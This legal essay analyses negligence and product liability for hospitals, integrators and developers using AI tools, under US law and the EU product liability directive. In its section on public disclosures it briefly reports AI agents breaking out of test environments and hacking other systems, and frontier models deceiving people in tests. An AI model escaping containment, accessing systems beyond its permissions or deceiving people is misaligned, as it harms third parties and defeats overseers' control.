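No hospital can test for everything. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), American juries weigh how likely an injury would have seemed to a reasonable defendant, how severe it could be, and what precautions were available. Judge Learned Hand expressed these factors as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L), or B < PL. Because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, he thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during working hours.

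Suppose the hospital could test its alert tool on its own old notes for $40,000, and that it puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10%. A flaw would cost $300,000 to fix. If the hospital missed it, the flaw would do $2 million of harm to patients over the life of the tool. The hospital pays for the test whatever happens, but pays for the fix only if the test finds something, so the expected burden is:

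$40,000 + (10% × $300,000) = $70,000

The expected harm is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. The burden is well below that, so a hospital that skips the test is negligent under Hand's formula. Skipping the test would be negligent even if the chance of a flaw were only 3%, since the burden would then be $49,000 and the expected harm $60,000.

Now suppose a missed flaw would do only $200,000 of harm, perhaps because nurses on this ward check every patient hourly anyway. The expected harm falls to $20,000, half the price of the test, so the hospital does not have to run the full test. But it could still ask the developer, directly or through the integrator, whether the model has trouble with abbreviated notes. Suppose asking takes $1,000 of staff time and there is an even chance that the developer would reveal the flaw if it existed. The hospital then has a 5% chance of learning of a flaw. It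 would not spend $300,000 on a fix to prevent $200,000 of harm, so assume it would instead spend $20,000 training nurses to write "not" in full. The expected burden of asking is $1,000 plus 5% of $20,000, or $2,000, and the expected harm avoided is 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, so a reasonable hospital would ask.

Asking the developer costs little because it has already tested the tool. If 200 hospitals bought the tool and each ran its own test, they would spend $8 million in total to find one flaw that the developer already had on file.

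The formula shows how the factors interact, but it will rarely decide a lawsuit, because judges usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done and don't give them the formula. The hospital's 10% is a guess, and the developer is in a much better position to make it. The formula also weighs injuries to patients, in dollars, against savings that go to the hospital. Abungu cites the tort scholar Gregory Keating, who objects to using cost-benefit analysis for physical harm and would require people to prevent it as far as is reasonably possible. On Keating's view, the hospital might owe its patients the $40,000 test even when the expected harm is only $20,000.

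### What a red flag changes

A red flag raises the probability in Hand's formula. Suppose the potential harm is still $200,000 and a nurse reports that the tool sent no page for a patient whose notes read "not resp to fluids". The tool might miss a patient for other reasons, but say that such a report is four times as likely if the tool has the flaw as if it doesn't. The odds of a flaw were 1 to 9 and are now 4 to 9, so the chance rises from 10% to about 31%. The full test is now due:

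| What the hospital considers | Chance of a flaw | Harm if missed | Expected burden | Expected harm avoided | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 10% | $2,000,000 | $70,000 | $200,000 | Yes |
| Full test | 10% | $200,000 | $42,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Asking the developer | 10% | $200,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| Full test after the nurse's report | 31% | $200,000 | $46,000 | $62,000 | Yes |

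A hospital that reasonably skipped the test in March may therefore have to run it in April. The nurse's report also makes the test easier, because the hospital can test only how the tool handles negations. If the hospital asks the integrator about negations and receives a brochure, it has not dealt with the red flag, because it has learned nothing that explains the nurse's report.

The same report could support a claim of willful blindness only if someone at the hospital drew the likely conclusion and then avoided confirming it. For negligence, it is enough that a reasonable hospital would have drawn that conclusion. The recruitment company in *Opus Labour* lost under a similar standard.

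### Expertise and industry custom

Section 12 of the Restatement refers to a person of reasonable intelligence "or of the superior intelligence of the actor", so a deployer with special expertise has to use that expertise. If a hospital employs data scientists who know that language models can mishandle negation, it can't defend itself by showing that most hospital managers have never heard of the problem. A small rural hospital gets some allowance for having no data scientists, but probably a limited one, because a reasonable person who can't judge whether a dangerous tool works finds somebody who can, or doesn't use it.

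Many deployers will reply that they did what everyone else does, an argument Judge Learned Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route had heard radio weather warnings and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply receivers, but Hand still held the owner of these two responsible, writing that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

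Many hospitals in the 2024 survey could not say that they had evaluated most of their predictive models for bias. Although this is common, a jury could still find all of them careless under *The T.J. Hooper*. Custom remains good evidence of what is practical, and it tends to hurt defendants more than it helps them. A hospital that skipped a check most others make will struggle to argue that the check was too expensive. Doctors are a partial exception, since many American states judge a doctor's treatment largely by what the profession customarily does. Choosing and checking software looks more like a management decision, so a hospital may not get the same protection.

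### Rite Aid's face recognition

The Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid shows what one American regulator expected of a company that used AI it had not built. In December 2023 the FTC, which enforces consumer-protection law, sued the pharmacy chain over software that compared shoppers' faces with a watchlist of suspected shoplifters and other offenders. Two outside vendors had supplied the software, one after the other. According to the complaint (FTC, 2023), the watchlist held at least tens of thousands of people. When the software found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Most entries came with an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

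In its contract, the original vendor made no promises about accuracy and disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifying people. The replacement vendor labeled each match "probable" in its alerts and advised discretion.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked the original vendor whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. Rite Aid tried the software in a few stores before expanding but did not measure how many of the matches were false. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". Once the system was running more widely, Rite Aid "was aware or should have been aware" that it produced numerous false matches. The company then changed vendors and again did not ask for test results.

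The alleged red flags were obvious. Over five days, the software sent more than 900 alerts for one person in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. A Rite Aid executive told a vendor that a single photograph had caused "dozens of false alerts" on the day an employee added it. Company policy required employees to record the outcome of every alert, but over about eight months they did not do so for roughly two-thirds of them, so Rite Aid could not have calculated its error rate even if it had tried.

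The FTC alleged that employees followed shoppers, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their families and called the police. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman, although employees described the watchlist photograph as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

The main effect of the vendors' disclaimers was that Rite Aid could not later claim to have relied on the vendors for accuracy, because they had refused in writing to vouch for it. The disclaimers were weak evidence that the product was faulty, since vendors put the same language in contracts for good products and bad ones. Rite Aid might have cited them as proof that accuracy was a known uncertainty that the vendors had declined to resolve, but a disclaimer only divides liability between the vendor and the buyer, and the shoppers had not agreed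 to it.

Rite Aid settled, so no court tried these allegations, and the complaint gives only the FTC's side. The FTC's proposed order would ban the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The order still needed approval from the bankruptcy court and a federal district court. According to the FTC's business guidance on the case, Rite Aid would also need solid proof of accuracy before using any other automated biometric surveillance system, and would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that inaccuracies were contributing to a risk of harm.

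The FTC sued Rite Aid under a statute that prohibits unfair business practices. A private claimant would have had to prove negligence under state law, but the two claims have a lot in common. The FTC argued that the harm was foreseeable, that Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and that no benefit to consumers or competition outweighed it. The head of its consumer-protection bureau called the company's conduct "reckless", but the face-recognition claim required only a failure to take reasonable measures, not proof that anyone at Rite Aid had deliberately avoided the truth.

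### When nobody predicted the failure

Anyone buying face-recognition software would expect it to confuse some faces. But language models sometimes fail in ways that surprise even their developers. When that happens, a defendant will argue that it could not have guarded against a failure nobody foresaw.

Abungu explains that foreseeability comes up at three points in an American negligence case. Judges in most states consider it when deciding whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. Juries consider it when deciding whether the defendant was careless, and again when deciding whether the injury was closely enough connected to the carelessness. In most courts, a defendant can be found careless even if the exact injury wasn't foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they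 were equally negligent because they created the same dangers. To decide whether the injury was closely enough connected, courts ask whether it "was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claimant can still lose at this point if the chain of events was too unexpected.

The outcome therefore depends a lot on how one describes the failure. The hospital will say that nobody could have known this model would drop the word "not" from notes above a certain density of abbreviations. The patient's family will say that a tool that reads notes will sometimes misread one, and that a patient may die if it does. When deciding whether the hospital was careless, most courts would use a description closer to the family's. But courts in some states also look at the details when deciding whether the hospital had any duty at all, and a judge there could dismiss the family's claim before a jury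 hears it.

Several scholars think this whole approach is hard to apply to AI. Yavar Bathaee, whose argument Abungu summarises, doubts that a reasonable person can be expected to foresee what a model will do if the people who built it cannot. Abungu replies that developers could build systems whose reasoning people can follow but choose designs that are more accurate and harder to explain, so they should not be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. Abungu proposes that judges treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when deciding whether its developer owed a duty. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless.

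To the objection that unpredictability is built into the technology, Abungu answers that developers still decide to use it. That answer seems too quick. The transparent alternatives Abungu names, such as simple decision trees and rule-based systems, cannot read a nurse's notes nearly as well as an opaque model can, so a developer may have to choose between an opaque model and no product. The argument may work better against the hospital, although Abungu makes it only about developers. The hospital could have bought an older risk score that adds up points for measures such as pulse and blood pressure, and that any doctor can check by hand. If it chose a less predictable tool because that tool catches more patients, it can defend the choice on those grounds, but it can hardly claim that the unpredictability surprised it.

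Ramakrishnan also defends negligence law against Gabriel Weil's argument that it cannot cover harms that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable behaviour can itself be careless. Using such a model in a hospital ward could presumably be careless for the same reason.

Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove by letting a jury find against the developer on the evidence of a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts already reason this way under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was negligent. Ramakrishnan proposes this partly because injured people may struggle to find expert witnesses, since many experts have worked for the large developers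 or depend on them for access. The proposal would help a patient's family less against the hospital, because a tool that turns "not responding" into "responding" suggests that somebody failed to test it properly, but that could be the developer or the integrator.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because AI programs do not have intentions the way people do, the people and companies that use them should be held to objective standards, such as reasonable care, whatever those users knew or meant. They add that replacing a human with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a night nurse carelessly misread "not responding to fluids", the hospital would normally be liable as the nurse's employer, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. If the alert tool makes the same mistake, the family may have to prove that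 the hospital was careless in choosing or checking the tool. Ayres and Balkin would remove this difference by treating the tool much like an employee.

English lawyers seem unlikely to follow them. In January 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, released a draft statement on liability for AI harms. The Taskforce's position is that an AI system is not a legal person, so an employer's automatic liability for its employees' wrongs does not extend to AI. The claimant has to find a person or company that was careless under the ordinary rules of negligence. The family's case in England would therefore depend heavily on what the hospital should have known.

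Writing about defamation in 2024, Ayres and Balkin thought that users had to take reasonable steps to verify a model's output, but that relying on it might become reasonable once invented answers were rare. Models are far more reliable now, and a hospital that double-checked every decision not to page would gain little from the tool. But a good general record does not excuse the hospital from following up the nurse's report, because the report is about a particular fault in its own tool.

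### What public disclosures add

Courts judge a deployer by what it knew or should have known at the time, and Abungu notes that they try to avoid hindsight. The date a hazard became public can therefore matter as much as the hazard itself.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems. Newpost.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek account of a Bloomberg report, adds that the European Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as December. Before then, a company whose agent broke into a stranger's computer could have argued with some force that nobody would have expected it. That argument is much weaker after the disclosures, because courts that look for a foreseeable type of harm now have a published example. Ramakrishnan similarly argues that developers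 can readily foresee that a model might commit fraud, because researchers have already seen frontier models deceive people in tests.

A similar incident can be foreseeable without being likely. The disclosed incidents happened during testing, and the version a customer uses may have safeguards that the tested version lacked. The likelihood also depends on what the deployer lets the system do. The disclosures have very little relevance to a hospital whose alert tool can only read notes and send pages. But if the same hospital gives an agent staff passwords and an internet connection to order supplies, the hospital should at least find out which model the agent runs on and what stops the agent from accessing other systems.

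Ramakrishnan discusses a case that suggests how a court might reason. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who committed fraud, because the bank knew or should have known from his past behaviour that he might. A model's published test record is a little like an employee's history, but it helps claimants less. The bank was dealing with one known person, whereas the model a deployer read about may not be the one in its product.

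The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid suggests that information about a technology in general can be enough to require a deployer to ask about its own system. The FTC alleged that many face-recognition systems produce more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people, and faulted Rite Aid for never checking whether its own system did. It did not allege that anyone had published such a finding about either vendor's product. By the same reasoning, a company using an agent from a third developer could not ignore the 2026 disclosures just because they named Anthropic and OpenAI. No court has ruled on that reasoning in the Rite Aid case, and without a limit it would require every deployer to investigate every fault found in any model. A sensible limit is that the deployer's system must be similar in the relevant respect, which for these incidents is the ability to act on other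 computers.

Deployers also have to know that the information exists. A reasonable hospital reads notices from its suppliers and warnings from its regulators, but nobody expects it to read every research paper. Incidents that reach the general press are harder to miss, but a public disclosure may contain too little to act on. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises large models, judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. A hospital can't be blamed for not knowing details that the regulator had to request. But it can tell from the requests that there is more to know, and it can ask its supplier.

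According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The outcome will matter to the two developers, but it should not change what deployers are expected to know, because a hazard is equally public whether or not the developer broke the law. Deployers also cannot be expected to know about a hazard before it is disclosed. A hospital that bought its agent in the spring was not careless for failing to predict a hazard disclosed later in the year, but it may be careless if it has since left the agent running with the same passwords and asked nobody about the hazard.

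## When ignorance is no defence to a product claim

A hospital can defend against a negligence claim by showing that it took reasonable care to learn about its alert tool, but the company that sold the tool may not have that defense against a product claim. Under strict product liability, a business that supplies a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if it was careful and did not know about the defect. But American courts apply this rule only to suppliers and only to products, and for some defects they still consider what anyone could have known at the time.

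### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) distinguishes manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. For example, if a soda bottle leaves the plant with a hairline crack and explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler is liable even if no inspection would have revealed the crack.

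The Restatement calls a product's design defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and its warnings defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. Both tests depend on which risks were foreseeable, not on which ones the supplier knew about. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), a shipyard worker sued asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn him. The Supreme Court of California let the manufacturers argue that the danger could not have been known from the best scientific knowledge available when they made and sold the product. A supplier can't use this defence merely because it didn't know of the danger, or because a reasonable company would have thought the risk too small to mention.

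Courts in some states, including Florida, ask whether a design was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, the supplier's knowledge may not matter.

The dropped negations look like a design or warning defect, because the fault is in every copy of the model. A server that loaded a corrupted copy would be more like the cracked bottle. To prove a design defect under the Restatement, the patient's family would have to propose a reasonable alternative, such as a simple program that searches the notes for "no" and "not" and pages a nurse if the model has left them out. The developer's test report would help the family prove that the risk was foreseeable, both to the developer and to the integrator, because it shows that testing could reveal the fault.

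### Users and suppliers

In American law, a deployer that only uses an AI tool is not strictly liable for its defects. In *Hector v. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center* (1986), a California appeals court refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective pacemaker because the hospital's business was treating patients, not selling pacemakers. Most American courts that have considered the question agree. The case against strict liability is even stronger for the alert tool, since the patient never receives it. The family can bring a product claim against the integrator and the developer, but they have to prove negligence in a claim against the hospital.

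The hospital's position changes if it supplies the tool to others. If it licenses the tool to a group of clinics, it is a distributor. If it supplies the tool under its own name, courts treat it as the manufacturer, even if everyone involved knows that somebody else wrote the software. If it alters the tool before passing it on, for example by adding instructions that make the model page less often, it is liable for any defect the alteration creates. A hospital that makes the same alteration only for its own wards is still a user, but it has given the developer an argument that the alteration caused the accident.

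In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent as an open legal question. They worry that companies would avoid using agents if the law made them strictly liable without practical ways to manage and insure the risk. For now, American deployers that only use AI face strict liability for its defects mainly if a statute imposes it.

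### Bought-in parts

An integrator may know as little about the model's faults as the hospital does, but courts have long held assemblers responsible for parts they bought. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from a reputable manufacturer that had supplied it with 80,000 others. Nobody claimed that Buick knew the wood was bad, but there was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and that Buick hadn't made one. New York's highest court upheld the verdict for MacPherson, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that Buick could not sell finished cars without subjecting their parts to "ordinary and simple tests".

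For the alert tool's integrator, an ordinary and simple test would be to run the model on a few hundred abbreviated nurses' notes and compare its readings with a nurse's. The developer's good reputation does not excuse the integrator from running that test. It might excuse the integrator from looking for faults unrelated to reading notes, because Cardozo also said that the duty to inspect varies with the thing inspected and the likelihood of danger.

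*MacPherson* was a negligence case, so Buick could have won by showing that no reasonable inspection would have found the bad wood. Strict liability later removed that defence. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), the Supreme Court of California held that the maker of a finished car cannot escape liability by showing that another company supplied the defective part. If a court treats the alert tool as a product, the integrator is in Ford's position.

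### Who has to warn the user

The duty to warn is harder to assign, because a developer can't easily reach the nurses who rely on its model. Under section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a supplier must warn users of a danger only if it has no reason to believe that they will realise the danger themselves. The official comments allow the supplier to warn an intermediary instead, depending on how reliable the intermediary is, how serious the danger is and how hard it would be to warn users directly. A developer that has found the dropped negations could therefore satisfy section 388 by warning a competent integrator, but not by staying silent.

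In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), the broker Special Electric had supplied the manufacturer Johns-Manville with crocidolite, an especially dangerous form of asbestos, which Johns-Manville put into cement pipe. William Webb handled the pipe at work and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Special Electric argued unsuccessfully that it had no need to warn anyone because Johns-Manville already knew all about asbestos.

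The Supreme Court of California ruled for Webb. It held that a supplier may leave the warning to an intermediary only if the supplier adequately warns the intermediary or sells to one that already knows the danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the intermediary to warn users. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. The evidence also didn't show that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

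Every integrator knows that language models make mistakes. Under *Webb*, that general knowledge would probably not excuse the developer from warning about a specific and more serious fault in reading medical notes. To use the defence, the developer would need to show that it told the integrator about the fault and expected the integrator to tell hospitals. If the developer had reason to know that the integrator's sales staff would leave the warning out, its reliance on the integrator would not be reasonable.

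An integrator might reply that it sells only the software around the model and should not have to warn about a model it did not build. Equipment makers argued something similar in *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). They had supplied the U.S. Navy with pumps, turbines and blowers that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. The Navy later added other companies' asbestos to much of the equipment. Two sailors developed cancer, and their families sued the equipment makers because the Navy was generally immune and some asbestos suppliers were bankrupt.

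The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the families by six votes to three. It held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. The dissenters thought that each company should warn about its own product, which it understands best. They also worried that too many warnings would lead users to ignore the important ones.

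The majority limited its rule to maritime law, so other courts may reject it. But the résumé and alert tools can't work without a language model, and their integrators chose the models themselves, which the pump makers mostly did not. An integrator with reason to know about the dropped negations would struggle to explain why it didn't tell the hospital, though one that has seen no sign of trouble is safer.

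### Resellers and innocent-seller statutes

Many American states protect companies that merely pass a product along, but the protection usually depends on what the seller knew. If a medical-supplies company resells the alert tool to small hospitals without changing it, section 82.003 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code generally shields the company from liability for harm the tool causes. A seller can lose this protection if it "actually knew of a defect" when it supplied the product, helped to design the product, altered it, or made incorrect factual claims about it that the buyer relied on. A seller can also lose protection if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. This matters if the integrator is a young company that may not last.

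Maryland's statute is stricter. The seller must show that it did not know of the defect and could not have discovered it with reasonable care. If three hospitals complained to the reseller about missed pages and the reseller kept selling the tool without asking why, it would probably lose its protection in Maryland. In Texas, the claimant would still have to prove that the reseller actually knew of the defect, or persuade the court that willful blindness is enough.

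The integrators of the résumé and alert tools get little protection from these statutes. They designed the finished products, so courts would probably classify them as manufacturers.

### Whether AI software is a product

American strict liability will not help the patient's family unless a court treats the alert tool as a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have typically viewed software as a service, and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models.

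*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is a leading ruling the other way. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app and then killed himself. Garcia sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, so she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true. She let most of the claims continue.

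Courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, so Conway separated the app's content from its design. Garcia complained about what the characters wrote about sex and suicide, but also that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent material, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from design choices like these. She relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product, in a case where a pedestrian claimed the app had distracted the driver who hit him.

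Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. Goldman also argues that an app's design is part of its maker's expression, and would never treat intangible things as products. The objection is quite strong for a chatbot, whose users come for the words, but weaker for the alert tool, which a nurse uses much as a pilot uses a chart. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the contents of a book about wild mushrooms were not a product, though two people had become seriously ill after relying on it. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, comparing them to a compass, and suggested that software might be one too if it fails to yield the result its makers designed it for.

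The hospital's subscription is probably not an obstacle to a product claim either. Conway noted in her order that the Florida Supreme Court has extended strict liability to businesses that lease out products.

Later events in *Garcia* left the question open. Conway refused to certify an immediate appeal, and Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) reports that the parties settled before any ruling on the merits. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites the decision as confirmation that courts are extending design-centred analysis from social media to AI. It may be right about the trend, but a trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other courts.

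Progress in 2026 was mostly procedural. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge ruled on a petition to coordinate lawsuits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The National Law Review reported that the coordinated proceeding covered twelve cases by May. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a strict liability suit over the suicide of a man who had killed his mother. The judge doubted that related state cases would settle everything in dispute, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither order decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

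A California jury found in March that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features. But SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes California courts as still deciding whether such features are products, and a jury can find negligence without answering that question.

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the claimant's lawyers about a lawsuit from November 2026, states that a 13-year-old girl used Google's Gemini chatbot heavily on a laptop her school had issued. The lawyers allege that the chatbot helped her plan her suicide, and that Google's executives knew the model was their most dangerous yet. Proof of what the executives knew would matter a great deal to her fraudulent concealment claim, but a defective-design claim does not require it. The school, as the deployer, is a user in the same sense as the hospital, so a claim against it would normally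 have to rest on something other than strict product liability.

### Model developers as component makers

If the alert tool is a product, the model inside it may be a component. Under section 5 of the Third Restatement, a component maker is liable if the component is itself defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. Neither ground requires proof that the component maker knew of the defect.

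Garcia argued that Google was a component maker because the model behind Character.AI had begun at Google. Conway held that Character Technologies' mere use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and had provided computing services without which it "wouldn't be a product". If true, this could amount to substantial participation. Conway contrasted it with an earlier case in which a company had helped the carmaker Saturn design its seats and the court found no substantial participation. Google denied the allegations, and its spokesperson said that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

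Goldman fears that, on this reasoning, any developer that lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever they build. Developers might then offer only their own products. Section 5 is narrower. A developer that rents out a model on standard terms and does not work on the alert tool has not substantially participated in the tool's design. The developer would be more exposed to liability if its engineers helped the integrator write the instructions for reading nurses' notes.

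The harder question is whether a general-purpose model that drops negations is itself defective. The developer will argue that its model is like timber, which is not defective just because a builder uses it in the wrong place. The family will reply that a language model is meant to read text correctly, and that "not" matters in almost every use. The family's argument seems better if the fault appears in many kinds of abbreviated text. If it appears only in one hospital's private shorthand, the developer has a good case that the integrator chose an unsuitable component.

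*Garcia* also shows that the same evidence can matter differently to two claims. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge. Conway noted that ignoring red flags, negligence and recklessness do not meet this requirement. But Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had reported dangers in LaMDA, the earlier model on which she said the app was based, and that Google had refused to release LaMDA in 2021 on safety grounds. Conway held that these allegations could support an inference of actual knowledge. Goldman points out that Google or Character Technologies may have fixed the problems later, which would weaken the inference. A fix would help Google against the component claim only if it removed the defect, regardless of what Google believed.

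### The European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 expressly includes software and AI systems in its definition of a product (Michot and Kristensen, 2026, *The New EU Product Liability Reform*). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the claimant need not prove fault.

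The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer integrated into the product or connected to it. A model that runs on its developer's own servers can therefore be a component. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplied it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is still liable for defects the software causes.

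The directive is stricter than American law towards some deployers. Anyone who puts their own name on a product, or develops one for their own use, counts as a manufacturer. So does anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A hospital has probably not made a substantial modification if it adjusts the alert threshold within the range in the manual, but it may well have if it retrains the model on its own notes or starts using the tool to decide who can go home. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a modifier is liable only so far as the defect results from the modification.

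| What the hospital does | American strict liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool on its own wards | Not liable | Not liable |
| Resells it unchanged | Liable as a seller, unless a statute protects it | Liable if nobody higher in the chain is established in the EU and it fails to name a supplier within a month |
| Sells it under its own name | Liable as a manufacturer | Liable as a manufacturer |
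| Substantially modifies it for its own wards | Not liable | Probably liable for defects the modification causes |
| Builds its own tool for its wards | Not liable | Probably liable as a manufacturer |

In every row, the hospital may still be liable for negligence. The one-month rule gives a European reseller a good reason to find out, before anybody is hurt, who supplied the tool.

#### Evidence and presumptions

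Under the directive, a court can also order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The family could probably obtain the developer's test report on dropped negations this way. If the developer refuses to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

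Courts must presume a defect in two other situations: when an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use causes the damage, and when the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. According to Inside Privacy, courts may also presume that a defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, but the family no longer has to explain exactly how the model lost the word "not".

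#### The undiscoverable defect

Ignorance is still a defence under the directive, but only if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the same defence under the older directive in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). It held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer actually knew or what was customary in its industry.

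The developer found the dropped negations by testing the model on abbreviated notes, and an integrator could have done the same. The integrator would therefore struggle to argue that the knowledge was inaccessible because it was in the developer's confidential file. That argument would be reasonable if finding the fault had required a secret technique. The defence is more plausible for a failure that no known test would have exposed. Even then, the new directive extends the relevant time through the period when the product remains under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that runs and updates its own model may lose the defence once researchers learn how to detect the fault.

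National legislators may abolish this defence. Inside Privacy lists nine countries that have kept it in their laws or bills, sometimes with exceptions for particular industries: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. Finland's bill does not include it.

#### National laws

A directive takes effect through national legislation, and many governments were slow to act. By 19 June 2026, only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Inside Privacy's list. Nine other member states, including Germany and the Netherlands, had published bills, and the remaining seventeen were not on the list. More have probably acted since, because the deadline is 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot sue a private company on the directive alone and would have to rely on existing national law.

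Denmark's bill would make distributors liable for product damage unless they can show that they were not at fault, and would hold them responsible even for negligence further up the supply chain. The burden of proof would therefore fall on a Danish reseller, whereas in Texas the claimant has to prove the reseller's knowledge.

Older products remain under the old rules, but Gibson Dunn warns that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring a product under the new ones. If a hospital bought its alert tool in 2025, a major model update in 2027 could change which law applies. The United Kingdom has not changed its product liability law, although the Law Commission is consulting on reform.

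### The patient and the job applicant

Suppose the alert tool drops a negation in 2027 and a patient dies in a German hospital that uses the tool as supplied. If Germany has enacted its bill by then, the family can claim against the integrator as manufacturer and against the developer as component maker. Neither can defend itself by proving it didn't know about the fault. Even if the hospital had ignored a nurse's report about missed pages, both companies would still owe the family full compensation, and they and the hospital would argue about who bears the cost.

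In Florida, the family could bring similar claims, but would first have to persuade a court that the alert tool is a product. They would not have the directive's presumptions, and would have to gather evidence through ordinary American pre-trial disclosure, which is broad but expensive. In either country, they would normally have to prove negligence to win a claim against the hospital.

The rejected job applicant has no claim under the European directive for losing a job opportunity because, as Gibson Dunn explains, the directive does not cover discrimination or purely economic loss. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, so an applicant who developed depression might try to claim for that, but would have to show that a tool for ranking résumés was unsafe and that its ranking caused the illness. American product liability law also generally requires injury to a person or damage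 to property.

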